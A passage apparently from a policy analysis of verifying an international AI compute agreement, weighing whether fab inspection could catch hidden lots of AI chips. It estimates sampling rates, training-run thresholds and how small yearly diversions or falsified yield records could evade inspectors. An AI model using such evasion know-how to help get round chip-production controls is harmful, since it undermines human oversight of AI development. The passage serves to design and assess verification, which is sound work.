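Scher and Thiergart give fab inspection and continuous monitoring a "High" rating for feasibility in less than a year, meaning they know of no major technological hurdle. The estimate assumes political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

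For 100 hidden lots, the rating is reasonable. Inspectors could count carriers, lock up scrap and search vehicles with existing equipment. About 580 carrier checks a year would give them a 95% chance of finding ghost lots. The exposure counters and test programs might take longer, because scanner makers and chip designers would have to help. For ten lots, inspectors would need to check about 460 carriers a month or install readers throughout the fab. If they relied on the blank-wafer balance, they would also have to account for new test wafers to within 0.4%. No fab has tried either under an AI agreement.

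Scher and Thiergart could reply that ten lots are too few to matter. They think verification should make a violation harder by multiple orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. An operator limited to 10,000 hidden dies meets that standard, with 1/288 of the computing power that the reference fab makes in a year, but 100,000 dies would provide 1/29, which is too much.

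Whether 1/288 is harmless depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, hidden H100s would reach those limits in the following times:

| Banned training run | 10,000 dies (10 lots) | 100,000 dies (100 lots) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
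| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 290 days |

The strictest limit, 10²⁴, comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A single hidden lot, with about 1,000 working dies, could exceed it in a month. The draft would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and one wafer yields more than 16 working dies. Ten hidden lots would therefore matter to an inspectorate enforcing that treaty, but probably not to one enforcing a limit of 10²⁷.

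In its post on covert projects, MIRI expects monitoring to cover "effectively all newly produced chips". The phrase fits the smaller goal amount, since an inspectorate that missed 10,000 dies would still have counted 99.7% of the reference fab's output. If it missed 100,000, it would have counted 96.5%. MIRI's guess already includes at least 10,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents, a stock MIRI expects to shrink as chips wear out.

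A fab that cheats every year would slow or reverse that decline. If 10% of hidden chips failed each year (an assumption, since MIRI knows of no good estimate), adding 10,000 a year would eventually sustain a stock of 100,000. Diversion that looks minor in one year's accounts could therefore reach the larger goal amount without exceeding the smaller one in any year. Inspectors would need to keep a running total of unexplained wafers and dies across years.

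Koopmanschap and Barten call control of new production "technically sufficient" today. They also consider it "in principle threshold-agnostic" because inspectors track every chip individually, so it still works when the forbidden amount of computing gets smaller. They make an exception for secret fabs, which become more plausible as the necessary scale falls.

Inside a declared fab, lowering the agreement's detection threshold makes sampling harder but doesn't affect exact counts. If inspectors read every wafer's mark and account for every die site, a single missing wafer leaves a discrepancy of one. If they rely on samples, they must examine 3,728 lots to detect ten false ones, compared with 425 to detect 100. If they rely on electricity use, scrap rates or yield trends, they can't distinguish ten false lots from ordinary variation.

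Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis assumes successful implementation and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It therefore does not cover an operator that falsifies records with its government's help.

The best answer to hidden production is to stop all production at the fab, which is a last resort. Few plants can make these chips, and it is much easier to verify that a fab has stopped than to verify what a working one makes. A halt would end all six pathways at any threshold. It would also end the reference fab's output of 270,000 wafers a year of phone processors and other ordinary products, unless inspectors could let those continue without reopening the route for mislabeled accelerators. Governments would accept that loss only with good reason. If an operator hid ten lots by falsifying yield, they would have no such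 reason unless someone had retested the rejects.
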